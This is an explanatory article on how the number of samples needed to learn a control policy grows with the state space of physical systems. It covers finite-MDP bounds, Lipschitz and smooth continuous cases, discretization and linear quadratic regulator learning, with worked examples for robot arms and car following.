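# How the number of samples needed to learn a control policy grows with the state space of a physical system

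## What a state space is and how samples are counted

In a cyber-physical system, software measures a physical process through sensors and controls it through actuators. Examples include robots, cars with automatic braking and power grids. Engineers usually derive the control software from equations for the process. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries actions on the system, records what happened and how good the result was, and gradually improves its rule for choosing actions. Every trial takes time, wears parts or uses computing, and a system with more quantities to track generally needs more trials. How many more depends heavily on how one measures the system's size and what one counts as a trial.

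### States, actions and rewards

One control task is to move a robot arm's hand to a target using the motors in its joints. Another is to have a car follow the car ahead at a safe distance.

The state of a system is the list of quantities, such as positions and speeds, that describes it at one moment. For the arm, the state is the angle and turning speed of each joint. For the car, it is the gap to the car ahead and the speeds of both cars. An action is what the controller does next, such as applying a set of motor torques to the arm or some amount of throttle or brake to the car. A reward is a number that scores a single step, for instance by how close the hand is to its target, minus a penalty for energy use. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (Kober, Bagnell and Peters, 2013), a survey, describes a table tennis robot in the same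 terms. Its state covers the position and speed of the ball and of the robot's own joints, its actions are motor torques, and its reward could combine successful hits with energy use.

The standard model of such step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process. For tasks of fixed length, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of S states, a set of A actions, a horizon H, transition probabilities P and a reward between 0 and 1 for each step. The horizon is the number of steps in one episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. At each step the controller observes the state s and takes an action a, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities P(· | s, a). If an engineer knew P exactly, they could compute the best policy without collecting data. Reinforcement learning is for the case where P is unknown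 and the program has to learn from data.

An arm that makes 50 decisions a second and has ten seconds to reach its target has a horizon of 500 steps. Car following has no natural end. For such tasks, theorists usually discount the future by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ is slightly below 1. Then 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon, so γ = 0.998 corresponds to 500 steps.

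A state is Markov if the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Kober and colleagues point out that motors, gearboxes and communication links break this condition because they delay the effect of an action by several steps. Adding the most recent actions to the state restores the condition but makes the state much longer. For an arm with two joints, adding the last two pairs of torque commands doubles the state from four numbers to eight.

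### Dimension and number of states

Two different things go by the name "size of the state space". The state dimension, d, is how many quantities are in the list. The number of states, S, is how many distinct states there are once an engineer has cut the range of each quantity into cells and treats everything inside a cell as the same. With m cells for each quantity,

$$S = m^d.$$

A two-joint arm has two angles and two speeds, so d = 4. Dividing each quantity into 20 cells gives S = 20<sup>4</sup> = 160,000 states. A six-joint arm has six angles and six speeds, so d = 12 and S = 20<sup>12</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Tripling d therefore makes S about 26 billion times as large. Each extra joint adds two quantities, which multiplies S by 400.

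Dividing each dimension into 20 cells gives a coarse grid. If a joint can turn through a full circle, each cell covers 18 degrees, or an arc of about 31 centimetres at the tip of a one-metre arm. Halving the width of every cell multiplies the number of states by 16 for the two-joint arm and by 4,096 for the six-joint arm.

The mathematician Richard Bellman encountered this growth in the 1950s while studying optimal control and named it the curse of dimensionality. Kober and colleagues, who credit the term to his 1957 work, illustrate the problem with a robot that bounces a ball on a racket. The robot's arm has seven joints and the ball moves in three directions. Describing the state takes a position and a speed for each of these ten, or 20 quantities in all. Dividing each quantity into only ten cells gives 10<sup>20</sup> states.

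*Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Many Sensors and Actuators* (2011) notes that the number of possible actions also grows exponentially with the number of motors, because a robot can drive many motors at once. If each joint of the arm has only three torque settings, the two-joint arm has 9 possible actions and the six-joint arm has 729. The simplest learning methods keep a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a small robot with five actions and a state of six quantities, each divided into 20 cells. Its table would need 320 million entries, even without camera input.

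Grids of modest size have worked in industry. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a food-packaging task that one of them divided into 200,000 states, slightly more than the two-joint arm has. Several factories in the United States put the system into use. However, it used regression to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones, rather than learning about each state separately.

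The distinction between d and S matters most when reading theory. Theorists often prove that an algorithm needs a number of samples "polynomial in S". For a physical system, this is much less reassuring than polynomial growth usually is in computer science, because S is itself exponential in d. With 20 cells per dimension, a requirement proportional to S grows as 20<sup>d</sup>, and one proportional to S² grows as 400<sup>d</sup>. Adding one joint to the arm multiplies the first by 400 and the second by 160,000. A bound can therefore be polynomial in S, and even the best possible, and still require too many samples to be practical for an arm of ordinary size.

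However, S counts the cells in a grid, and a grid is a poor description of the machine itself. Some cells hold combinations of angle and speed that the arm never reaches. Neighbouring cells usually behave alike, because a small change in a joint angle seldom changes the effect of a torque much, except in cases such as contact with a table. The full count of S applies to a program that learns about every cell separately.

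### What counts as a sample

A sample is one observed step, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Some theorists count episodes instead, and K episodes of H steps give K × H samples. The difference in units is easy to miss when comparing results. For the arm with a horizon of 500, two thousand episodes are a million samples.

The sample complexity of a task is the number of samples needed to find, with high probability, a policy within a set error of the best. Both qualifications are settings that someone has to choose. Let V be the total reward that a policy earns on average over an episode, V* the total for the best policy, and π̂ the policy that the algorithm returns. The requirement is

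$$V^{*} - V^{\hat{\pi}} \le \varepsilon \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

Here ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of failure. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and an episode has 500 steps, the largest possible total is 500, so ε = 25 allows a shortfall of 5 per cent of that maximum. δ is needed because the data are random, and an unlucky run can cause any algorithm to fail.

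The number of samples depends much more strongly on the allowed error ε than on the allowed chance of failure δ. The error of an average over N noisy observations shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so halving ε takes about four times as many samples. Two sample counts for the same machine can therefore differ a hundredfold because one was calculated for a tenth of the error. In the bound that Chen and colleagues give for estimating how good a given policy is, δ appears only inside a logarithm, and cutting it from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent less than doubles the number of samples.

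It also matters how the samples reach the program. Chen and colleagues build their whole treatment around three arrangements.

Sampling is most convenient when the program can choose any state and action and receive a next state drawn from the true probabilities. Theorists call this access to a generative model. A computer simulation of the arm can provide it, because software can set the joints to any angles and speeds before each step, but nobody can place a physical arm in mid-swing at a chosen speed. Access to a generative model removes the need for exploration, which means taking actions to learn what they do rather than because they are known to be good.

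When the program gathers samples by acting, it gets data only from the states its actions lead to. To collect samples with the elbow straight and the shoulder turning fast, it must first find a motion that ends in that state, and at the start it has no information about which states it can reach. Theorists call this online reinforcement learning. They often score an algorithm by its regret, the total reward lost over all episodes compared with following the best policy from the start, so poor early trials increase it. Chen and colleagues show how to convert a limit on regret into a sample complexity by choosing at random one of the policies the algorithm used.

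The remaining arrangement is offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from stored data, such as logs of people driving. It cannot collect anything the logs lack, so how well they cover the relevant states and actions matters more than how many samples they contain. Chen and colleagues measure this coverage by dividing how often the best policy would visit each pair of state and action by how often that pair occurs in the data, then taking the largest ratio. Suppose the best car-following policy spends 2 per cent of its steps braking hard at a short gap, while logs of cautious drivers contain that combination in 0.01 per cent of steps. The ratio for that pair is 200. In the simplest case, a choice among fixed options with no changing state, the number of stored samples that suffices grows in proportion to the largest ratio.

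Samples are also either physical, meaning steps taken on the real machine, or simulated, meaning steps taken in a computer model of it. Many experimenters run the simulator forward from a starting position, as they would run the machine, so the program cannot draw samples at will and has to explore in simulation too.

### From steps to machine time

When samples come from a physical machine, the number of steps can be converted to running time. At 50 steps a second, one million steps take 5.6 hours of continuous running, 100 million take 23 days, and 10 billion take about 6.3 years. Several identical machines can share the work and finish sooner, but the total number of samples stays the same.

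The table applies the same rate to the grids described above. The last column gives the time needed to visit every state exactly once, generously assuming that the machine can always step directly to a state it has not yet visited.

| System | State dimension d | Number of states S at 20 cells | One visit to every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following one car | 3 | 8,000 | under 3 minutes |
| Two-joint arm | 4 | 160,000 | 53 minutes |
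| Car, tracking two cars ahead | 5 | 3.2 million | 18 hours |
| Six-joint arm | 12 | 4.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2.6 million years |
| Seven-joint arm with a ball | 20 | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> years |

One visit to each state is also far too few, because the program has to try several actions there and repeat each one to average out the noise.

The rate of 50 steps a second is a choice. Kober and colleagues report that manufacturers fix the control frequency of most robots between 500 and 3,000 steps a second, but a learned policy may issue commands more slowly. At 500 steps a second, a million samples take only 33 minutes, but the ten-second reaching task has a horizon of 5,000 steps instead of 500. Sample counts from experiments with different control rates are therefore not directly comparable, and hours of machine time are often a fairer measure.

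Learning on a real machine also takes longer than the conversion suggests. According to Kober and colleagues, hardware wears out and needs repair, someone often has to reset the task by hand (for example, by putting a fallen pole back on the robot that was balancing it), and nobody can speed up a task on a real robot. They conclude that limiting time on the machine is often more important in robotics than limiting memory or computation.

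Researchers disagree about how much the number of samples must grow as the table grows, and they hold four views. The number of samples may grow with the number of states, as worst-case bounds suggest. It may instead depend on the structure of the dynamics, meaning the rules by which the state changes. Simulation and larger neural networks may make learning practical in high-dimensional state spaces. Or it may be best to shrink the state space before learning, by state abstraction, which groups many states into one.

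## The view that samples grow with the number of states

If an engineer knows only that a system has S states and A actions, a learning program must learn what each action does in each state, so the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to S. Theorists have proved that one algorithm needs at most roughly that many samples on every finite problem, and that every algorithm needs at least that many on some finite problem. The lower limit applies even to algorithms nobody has invented yet, so a larger neural network or a better exploration method cannot get below it. The upper limit is useful where mistakes are expensive, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about the machine's physics that could prove false.

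### The bound for finite problems

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a program that learns by acting can find a policy within ε of the best, with high probability, after about

$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Each episode has H steps, so this is SAH<sup>4</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> samples. The bound holds for every permitted error, however large or small. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of such results, treats it as the baseline that every guarantee for a more specialised class of problems has to reproduce.

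The factor SA counts the pairs of state and action whose consequences the program has to learn. The factor 1/ε<sup>2</sup> comes from averaging out noise. Writing the permitted error as a fraction x of the largest possible return, so that ε = xH, turns the bound into SAH/x<sup>2</sup> episodes. Two of the three powers of H therefore appear only because returns, and the noise in them, grow with the length of the episode. The third appears because the theorem allows the system's behaviour to change from step to step. The same torque in the same state may have one effect at step 3 and another at step 80, so the program has SAH things to learn instead of SA.

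A short calculation shows why the bound is not larger. Suppose the program has tried an action n times in a given state at a given step. Its estimate of the future reward is then off by about σ/√n, where σ is the spread of that reward across the possible next states and can be as large as H. The spreads cannot all be large in the same episode, because their squares add up to the variance of the total return, which is at most H<sup>2</sup>. The errors over the H steps therefore add up to at most √(H<sup>3</sup>/n), so n = H<sup>3</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> trials are enough. If every spread were H, the errors would add up to H<sup>2</sup>/√n, and the program would need H<sup>4</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> trials. Multiplying H<sup>3</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> by the SAH combinations of state, action and step gives SAH<sup>4</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> samples.

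For tasks without a natural end, such as car following, the corresponding figure is

$$\frac{S A}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}\ \text{samples}.$$

Prashant and Easwaran (2025), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Sample-Efficiency using Local Approximation*, list this rate, including its logarithms, for an algorithm with access to a generative model. Here 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon. It is raised to the third power, rather than the fourth as in the episodic rate, because the discounted model assumes that the system behaves the same way at every step.

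According to Zhang and colleagues, the episodic rate cannot be improved even with a generative model, that is, when the program may start the system in any state it likes. In the worst case, then, the difficulty of reaching the right states adds nothing to the order of the bound, and the whole cost comes from the number of separate facts to estimate. (Exploring before anyone has specified a reward is dearer, by a further factor of S.)

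### Why the number of states enters in proportion

To prove a lower limit, one constructs a problem on which every algorithm does badly. Zhang and colleagues use the limit from Domingues and colleagues (2021). A simplified version of the argument shows where S comes from.

A hypothetical machine waits at the start of each episode. At a random moment in the first half, it moves at random to one of S states, where the program chooses one of A actions. The action leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, or to a bad state, which gives none. In each of the S states, one action leads to the good state with probability ½ + Δ, and the others do so with probability ½. The better action varies between states and steps without any pattern.

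At least half the episode is still to come, so missing the better action lowers the expected return by at least ΔH/2. To come within ε of the best policy's return, a program must therefore find most of the better actions when Δ is a little above 2ε/H. If the allowed error is 1 per cent of the maximum return, the better action succeeds about 52 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. Telling these rates apart takes on the order of 1/Δ<sup>2</sup> trials, here 2,500. The program needs this many trials for each of A actions, in each of S states, at each of about H/2 steps, and each episode supplies only one trial. Multiplying these gives on the order of SAH × H<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> episodes, which matches the bound.

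The bound is proportional to S only because the better action varies from state to state "without any pattern". A program that has found the better action in 999 states has therefore learned nothing about the thousandth. If the better actions followed any pattern, such as one action being better in all states on the left, the argument would fail and the bound would no longer hold.

*Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, a timeline of results in the field, lists a 1999 method by Kearns, Mansour and Ng whose sample count does not depend on S. The method needs a generative model, which it uses to simulate every action several times from the current state, then every action from each resulting state, and so on down a tree. It doesn't use the number of states, but the tree grows exponentially with the horizon. With 9 actions and 100 steps, trying each sequence of actions just once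 takes 9<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>95</sup>, trials.

### From the square of S to S

Theorists took 25 years to get from the first polynomial guarantees to the settled rate, and most of that work went into removing extra powers of the number of states S and the horizon H. In 1998, Kearns and Singh published a guarantee polynomial in the number of states for systems in which the effect of the starting state fades reasonably fast. Brafman and Tennenholtz published a simpler algorithm, R-max, in 2001. It assumes that any state-action pair it has tried fewer than m times gives the maximum reward. The resulting policy therefore steers towards unfamiliar pairs until none worth reaching remain.

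*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), which builds on R-max, quotes its bound for discounted problems. Apart from about

$$\frac{S^2 A}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^6}$$

steps, the algorithm's policy is always within ε of the best. One factor of S comes from the number of pairs. The other comes from m, which itself grows with S, because the proof requires a good estimate of the probability of every possible next state.

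In 2006 Strehl, Li and colleagues showed that the number of samples need grow only as SA. This was surprising because a full model of the system has S<sup>2</sup>A numbers, one probability for every combination of state, action and next state. A program can therefore act nearly as well as possible long before it has an accurate model. To choose an action, it needs only the average value of what follows, which is one number for each pair of state and action, and errors in the probabilities largely cancel in that average.

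By 2017 Azar and colleagues had an algorithm, UCBVI, with the best possible rate for very large amounts of data. For smaller amounts, an additional term proportional to S<sup>2</sup> dominated their bound. Zhang and colleagues call this a burn-in cost, the amount of data an algorithm needs before its guarantee becomes the best possible. Later algorithms reduced this cost, but they either added powers of H or kept the S<sup>2</sup>. Zhang and colleagues removed the burn-in cost by modifying one of these algorithms, Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP), and finding a new way to handle the statistical dependence between the model estimated from the data and the values computed from that model.

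Posterior sampling is one of the simplest ways to explore. The program keeps a probability distribution over the systems it might be facing, draws one at random, acts for an episode as if that one were real, and updates the distribution. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the unmodified method reaches the same leading rate as the earlier result, whatever distribution it starts from. Their guarantee holds on average over systems drawn from that starting distribution, and it includes an S<sup>2</sup> term that matters when data are scarce.

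Prashant and Easwaran give an algorithm whose sample bound has A but not S in its logarithmic factor, provided that a single step can only reach nearby states. For the two-joint arm with 160,000 states, 9 actions, γ = 0.99 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the logarithm falls from about 22 to about 10. However, their bound grows as 1/ε<sup>3</sup>, whereas the best previous one grows as 1/ε<sup>2</sup>. At ε = 0.1 this makes the bound ten times larger, which more than cancels the reduction in the logarithm.

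In November 2026 Chen and colleagues described the limits as settled for several major models of finite problems but not for all. They also say it is still an open question whether model-free methods, which learn values directly without estimating transition probabilities, can match the best rate everywhere while keeping their small memory. For the arm with a horizon of 100, a model-free method stores about 1.4 × 10<sup>8</sup> numbers, while a method that stores every transition probability may need 2.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>.

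### The two-joint arm in numbers

Take the two-joint arm with its 160,000 states and 9 actions. Let an episode last 100 steps, which is two seconds at 50 steps a second. The largest possible return is 100, and an error of a tenth of that is ε = 10. The formula gives

$$\frac{160{,}000 \times 9 \times 100^3}{10^2} = 1.44 \times 10^{10}\ \text{episodes}.$$

This is 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> steps, or about 910 years of continuous running, even though the arm is small, the grid is coarse and the allowed error is large. The program would try each action about 10,000 times in each state at each step of the episode.

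The bounds that Zhang and colleagues collect show how much the theory has improved. The table gives their values for the same arm, again without constants or logarithms. UCBMQ is an algorithm that Ménard and colleagues published in 2021.

| Algorithm | Year | Episodes sufficient | Two-joint arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | 2017 | SAH<sup>3</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> + S<sup>2</sup>AH<sup>3</sup>/ε | 2.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
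| MVP, original | 2021 | SAH<sup>3</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> + S<sup>2</sup>AH<sup>2</sup>/ε | 2.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| UCBMQ | 2021 | SAH<sup>3</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> + SAH<sup>4</sup>/ε | 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| MVP, modified | 2023 | SAH<sup>3</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> |

The 2023 result gives a sample count 1.6 million times smaller than the 2017 result for the same arm. Nearly all of the 2017 count came from the burn-in term.

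Leaving out the logarithms makes the figures in all four rows too low. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues includes the fifth power of the logarithm of SAHK/δ, where K is the number of episodes and δ is the allowed chance of failure. For the arm, this logarithm is about 45, and its fifth power is nearly 200 million. The formula is reliable for growth, since doubling S doubles the requirement apart from a slight change in the logarithm, but it is close to useless for predicting how long a particular arm must run.

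It is also far too pessimistic for a real arm. One reason is that the arm's mechanics do not change between step 3 and step 80. For systems with fixed behaviour, the best possible rate, given by Goo and Hong, translates into SAH<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> episodes, a hundredth of the earlier figure here. That is still 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> steps, or nine years of running.

The formula also assumes as much randomness as the rewards allow, while a well-built arm responds almost the same way each time. Zhang and colleagues derive a second bound that shrinks with the variance of the system. For a perfectly repeatable system whose behaviour may still vary with the step, the sample requirement drops to about SAH<sup>2</sup>/ε, or 1.4 × 10<sup>9</sup> episodes. They prove that the term that produces this remaining requirement is unavoidable. Without noise, one trial of each action is enough to learn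 its effect, but the program still has to make that trial in every state and at every step. Removing all the noise therefore cuts the number of episodes by a factor of ten, and the rest are needed because the states are treated as unrelated.

The bound is also pessimistic for reasons that depend on the task. The lower-bound construction makes the best action barely better than the rest, but in many states of a real task most actions are plainly bad, and a few trials rule them out. Steier describes guarantees that use this fact by replacing the factor SA with a sum over state-action pairs, in which an action counts for less the further it falls short of the best one. The factor SA also includes cells that the arm never reaches.

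### Continuous states and covering numbers

An arm's angles and speeds vary continuously, so S is infinite and the finite bound gives no guarantee. Some assumption has to limit how much can change between one state and another. *Projection by Convolution* (Maran, Metelli and colleagues, 2024) explains why. If one action in a continuous range has a reward of 1 and every other action has a reward of 0, no algorithm can find that action.

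The mildest common assumption is Lipschitz continuity, which limits the slope of the rewards and of the dynamics. For rewards it means

$$|R(s,a)-R(s',a')| \le L_r\left(\lVert s-s'\rVert + \lVert a-a'\rVert\right),$$

so two situations that differ by a small distance differ in reward by at most L<sub>r</sub> times that distance. For the dynamics, the two distributions of the next state must also be close. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. The constant here is L<sub>p</sub>. If L<sub>p</sub> = 1.1, a gap between two states can grow by at most 10 per cent in one step.

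Under this assumption, the covering number replaces S. It is the smallest number of points such that every point of the space lies within distance r of at least one of them. *Local Linearity* (Maran, Papini and colleagues, 2024) scales every quantity to run from −1 to 1 and uses a cover of at most (2/r)<sup>d</sup> points. With r = 0.1 and the four state quantities of the two-joint arm, this bound is 20<sup>4</sup> = 160,000, the same as the grid. From here on, d counts the dimensions of state and action together, because the program has to distinguish torques as well as positions. The two-joint arm has d = 6 and the six-joint arm has d = 18.

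The sample count follows from two factors. To keep the error from lumping points together below ε, the cells must have a width proportional to ε, which takes on the order of ε<sup>−d</sup> cells. Averaging out the noise takes on the order of ε<sup>−2</sup> samples in each cell. The total grows as

$$\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}.$$

If the maximum return is 1 and the permitted error is 0.1, adding one dimension means repeating the whole set of cells at ten positions along the new axis, so the number of samples rises tenfold. At an error of 0.05, it rises twentyfold. An extra joint adds three dimensions (an angle, a speed and a torque), so at an error of 0.1 it multiplies the number of samples by a thousand.

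Zhu and Dunson (2019), in *Stochastic Lipschitz Q-Learning*, reached this rate with an algorithm that learns by acting, and derived a matching lower bound from the one for finite problems. The algorithm starts with one cell covering all states and actions. Once it has visited a cell often enough, it cuts the cell in half along every dimension, producing 2<sup>d</sup> smaller cells. The number of visits required before a cut quadruples each time the width halves, so the averaging error and the error from the cell's width shrink together.

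### The horizon makes matters worse

Maran and colleagues proved a much harsher lower limit for Lipschitz systems in *Projection by Convolution*. Every algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$L_p^{\,d(H-2)}\,\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}$$

samples on some such system, even when the program may query a simulator at any state and action. If L<sub>p</sub> is above 1, the number grows exponentially in the horizon as well as in the dimension.

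The proof uses a system whose outcome depends only on the first two actions. The first action becomes the second state. That state and the second action then go through an unknown function, whose extremely small output becomes one coordinate of the third state. Each later step multiplies the state by L<sub>p</sub>, and the only reward is the size of that coordinate at the end, so a tiny early difference grows by a factor of L<sub>p</sub><sup>H−2</sup>. Finding the best two actions therefore amounts to finding the peak of a function of d variables whose slope may be as large as L<sub>p</sub><sup>H−2</sup>, and the peak of such a steep function may occupy a very small region. Observing the intermediate states does not help, because the noise is as large as the signal.

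Systems that amplify small differences are common. When a weight is balanced upright on a light one-metre rod, a small tilt can grow about twentyfold in a second, or about 6 per cent in each fiftieth of a second. With L<sub>p</sub> = 1.06, d = 6 and H = 100, the horizon factor is close to 10<sup>15</sup>. This is the limit for the worst system with that constant. The rod is a much milder case because it amplifies errors along only one direction and its physics is the same each time. If L<sub>p</sub> is below 1, differences die out and the horizon factor does not add to the number of samples.

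Zhu and Dunson's upper bound has no exponential dependence on the horizon, but it is consistent with the exponential lower bound because it assumes more. It requires nearby states to have nearly the same probability of reaching each next state, which a perfectly repeatable machine cannot satisfy. If two arms start a millimetre apart, they end the step about a millimetre apart, each with certainty, so their distributions have no next state in common. The Wasserstein distance between those distributions is still only about a millimetre. The exponential lower bound therefore applies to repeatable machines, although noise-free motion would seem the easier case.

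### Smoother systems

A Lipschitz function may have a kink anywhere. If functions are smoother, a few measurements determine more of their shape, and the exponent falls. Maran and colleagues measure smoothness by an order ν. Lipschitz systems have ν = 0, and each further unit means one more continuous derivative. The formal requirement concerns the step at which an algorithm computes the value of each state and action from the values one step later. Given a smooth function, this step has to return another that is equally smooth. They then prove that, with a generative model, the number of samples grows as

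$$\varepsilon^{-\left(2+\frac{d}{\nu+1}\right)},$$

and that no algorithm can achieve a smaller exponent.

The algorithm approximates the value function by a sum of sines and cosines up to a chosen frequency N. The sum has at most (2N + 1)<sup>d</sup> coefficients, and its error shrinks as N<sup>−(ν+1)</sup>. To reduce the error to ε, N must grow as ε<sup>−1/(ν+1)</sup>, which gives on the order of ε<sup>−d/(ν+1)</sup> coefficients. Each coefficient acts like a state and needs about ε<sup>−2</sup> samples. A smoother function needs fewer coefficients, and every sample helps to fit many of them, so an observation in one region does carry information about others. Ordinary curve fitting would not achieve this scaling when d is large, because the approximation error can grow with the square root of the number of coefficients. Maran and colleagues avoid this by adding carefully chosen random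 shifts to the points they query, so that they fit a function the sum can represent exactly.

The table shows ε<sup>−(2+d/(ν+1))</sup> at an error of 0.1.

| Order of smoothness ν | Two-joint arm, d = 6 | Six-joint arm, d = 18 | Effect of one more dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Lipschitz) | 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> | × 10 |
| 1 | 10<sup>5</sup> | 10<sup>11</sup> | × 3.2 |
| 2 | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>8</sup> | × 2.2 |
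| 5 | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>5</sup> | × 1.5 |

These are growth rates and omit a constant that is itself exponential in d and H, so the true requirement is much larger. The comparison between rows still matters, because each added dimension multiplies the figure by about 1.5 with five derivatives and by 10 without any. An engineer has to know ν in advance to use the result, since too low a value wastes samples and too high a value voids the guarantee.

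A real arm is probably not this smooth. Its equations of motion are smooth to every order when it moves freely, but not when it touches a table. Even without contact, the value function usually has kinks, because the best torque can switch abruptly from one extreme to the other, for example where swinging left becomes better than swinging right. Random disturbances round off these kinks, because the value is then averaged over possible next states on both sides.

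*Local Linearity* proves a theorem based on that observation. It defines "mildly smooth" problems as those in which a single step of the dynamics converts any bounded function into a smooth one. For this class, Maran and colleagues give an algorithm that learns by acting and whose regret is polynomial in the horizon, so the exponential lower limit does not apply. However, the algorithm is computationally inefficient, and its bound translates into a sample requirement with an exponent of 2 + 2d/ν, where ν = 1 now stands for the Lipschitz level. The dimension counts twice as much in this exponent as in the optimal rate with a simulator. They acknowledge that terms exponential in d remain, but argue that no method could avoid this, since even one-step problems become unlearnable unless the dimension grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of episodes.

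### Grids that come with a guarantee

Many engineers choose a grid and apply an algorithm for finite problems. The finite bound then applies to the grid but may not apply to the machine, because a cell is not a proper state. Two arm positions in the same cell can lead to different neighbouring cells under the same torque, so the probability of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the cell the arm is, and therefore on how it got there. The 20 cells per quantity in the example above were chosen only for convenience.

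*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State-Spaces Through Discretization* (Prashant, 2025) covers systems with continuous states and continuous time. Guarantees for finite problems do not carry over to an arbitrarily chosen grid, so the method solves an optimisation problem to find a bucketing function, which assigns each continuous state to a bucket. The constraints keep the error caused by bucketing below a limit with high confidence. An algorithm for finite problems can then run on the buckets, and its guarantee extends to the original system.

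*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) gives a similar guarantee. If the buckets are small and both dynamics and rewards are Lipschitz, its bound for finite problems holds with the number of buckets in place of S. An engineer can use these results to determine when the finite bound applies to a real machine, but the number of small buckets needed still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

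Uneven grids can reduce that number. *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (Sinclair, Banerjee and Yu, 2019) proposes an algorithm that refines the grid only where the program often goes and where estimated returns are high. For car following, that would mean fine cells around safe gaps at normal speeds and coarse cells for situations that a good driver never enters. The algorithm matches the earlier worst-case guarantees without being told the best cell size in advance, and it did much better than a uniform grid in the paper's experiments. The guarantees in *Adaptive Discretization in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2021) depend on the zooming dimension, which measures how fast the number of cells needed to cover the near-best choices grows as the cells shrink. This dimension can be well below d if good behaviour occupies a thin slice of the space,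 but otherwise it equals d.

### What the case assumes

All of these results depend on how much a learner can infer about other states from samples of one state. In the finite bound it can infer nothing, because the better action in each state is independent of the others. In the Lipschitz bound it can infer something about only the next few cells. Higher smoothness extends this range and so lowers the exponent.

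Prashant and Easwaran state the assumption openly and use it to save samples. They argue that the value of one state hardly affects the value of another when the two are more than a certain number of steps apart, so the program can learn different regions separately. They set that number at log_γ(ε(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it is almost 690 steps, or about 14 seconds for an arm that makes 50 decisions a second. An arm can get from any position to almost any other in that time, so each region would contain nearly the whole state space, leaving little to learn separately.

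Their argument is about values, the rewards that can follow from a state. For a physical machine, the more important question is whether dynamics learned in one state apply in others. The arm has the same link lengths, masses and friction wherever it is, and these few numbers largely determine what a torque does at every angle. Steier's survey covers many such assumptions, each of which replaces the factor SA with a smaller measure of complexity. The worst-case count applies in full only if knowing a torque's effect at one elbow angle doesn't help predict its effect at a distant one.

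## The view that the structure of the dynamics matters more than dimension

Knowing a torque's effect at one elbow angle usually helps to predict its effect at another, so control theorists count the unknown numbers in a system's equations instead of its states. In a linear system, each state variable's next value is a weighted sum of the current state variables and the inputs, such as motor torques. With n state variables and m inputs, each sum has n + m weights, so the system has n(n + m) unknown numbers.

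The six-joint arm has n = 12 and m = 6, so its linear model has 216 unknown numbers, compared with 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> grid cells. Each step gives one equation for each of the 12 quantities, so without noise 18 suitably varied steps would determine all 216 unknowns. A seventh joint raises the number of unknowns to 294 and multiplies the number of cells by 400. A real arm is approximately linear only for small motions around one posture, but engineers design many controllers from such approximations, and the linear case is simple enough for exact theory.

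### Learning the linear quadratic regulator

The standard problem for linear systems is the linear quadratic regulator, in which the cost of each step is a quadratic function of the state and the inputs:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad \text{cost}_t = x_t^{\top} Q x_t + u_t^{\top} R u_t.$$

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the state, u<sub>t</sub> the inputs and w<sub>t</sub> a random disturbance. The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, and B describes how the inputs change it. The engineer chooses Q and R, which set how heavily to penalize straying from the target and using the motors. In car following, the state could be how far the gap and the speeds are from their desired values, and the penalty would add up the squared deviations and the squared throttle commands. An engineer who knows A and B can compute the best policy directly. It is u<sub>t</sub> = Kx<sub>t</sub>, where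 K is a fixed table of m × n numbers (72 for the arm) found by solving the Riccati equation.

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, analysed what happens when A and B are unknown. Their learner runs N separate trials from rest, applies random inputs, and fits A and B to the data by least squares. To keep the proof simple, the fit uses only the last step of each trial. The guarantee on the fit starts at

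$$N \ge 8(n+m) + 16\log(4/\delta)$$

trials, which is 215 for the arm with a 5 per cent chance of failure. If each trial lasts 100 steps, this comes to 21,500 steps, or about seven minutes at 50 steps a second. At that point the bound on the error in B is about 14 times the ratio of the disturbance to the inputs. If the random inputs are 100 times as strong as the disturbance, the error is at most 0.14, and it shrinks as 1/√N from there.

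The cost Ĵ of the learned controller then exceeds the lowest possible cost J* by a limited fraction:

$$\frac{\hat{J}-J^{*}}{J^{*}} \le C\sqrt{\frac{(n+m)\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

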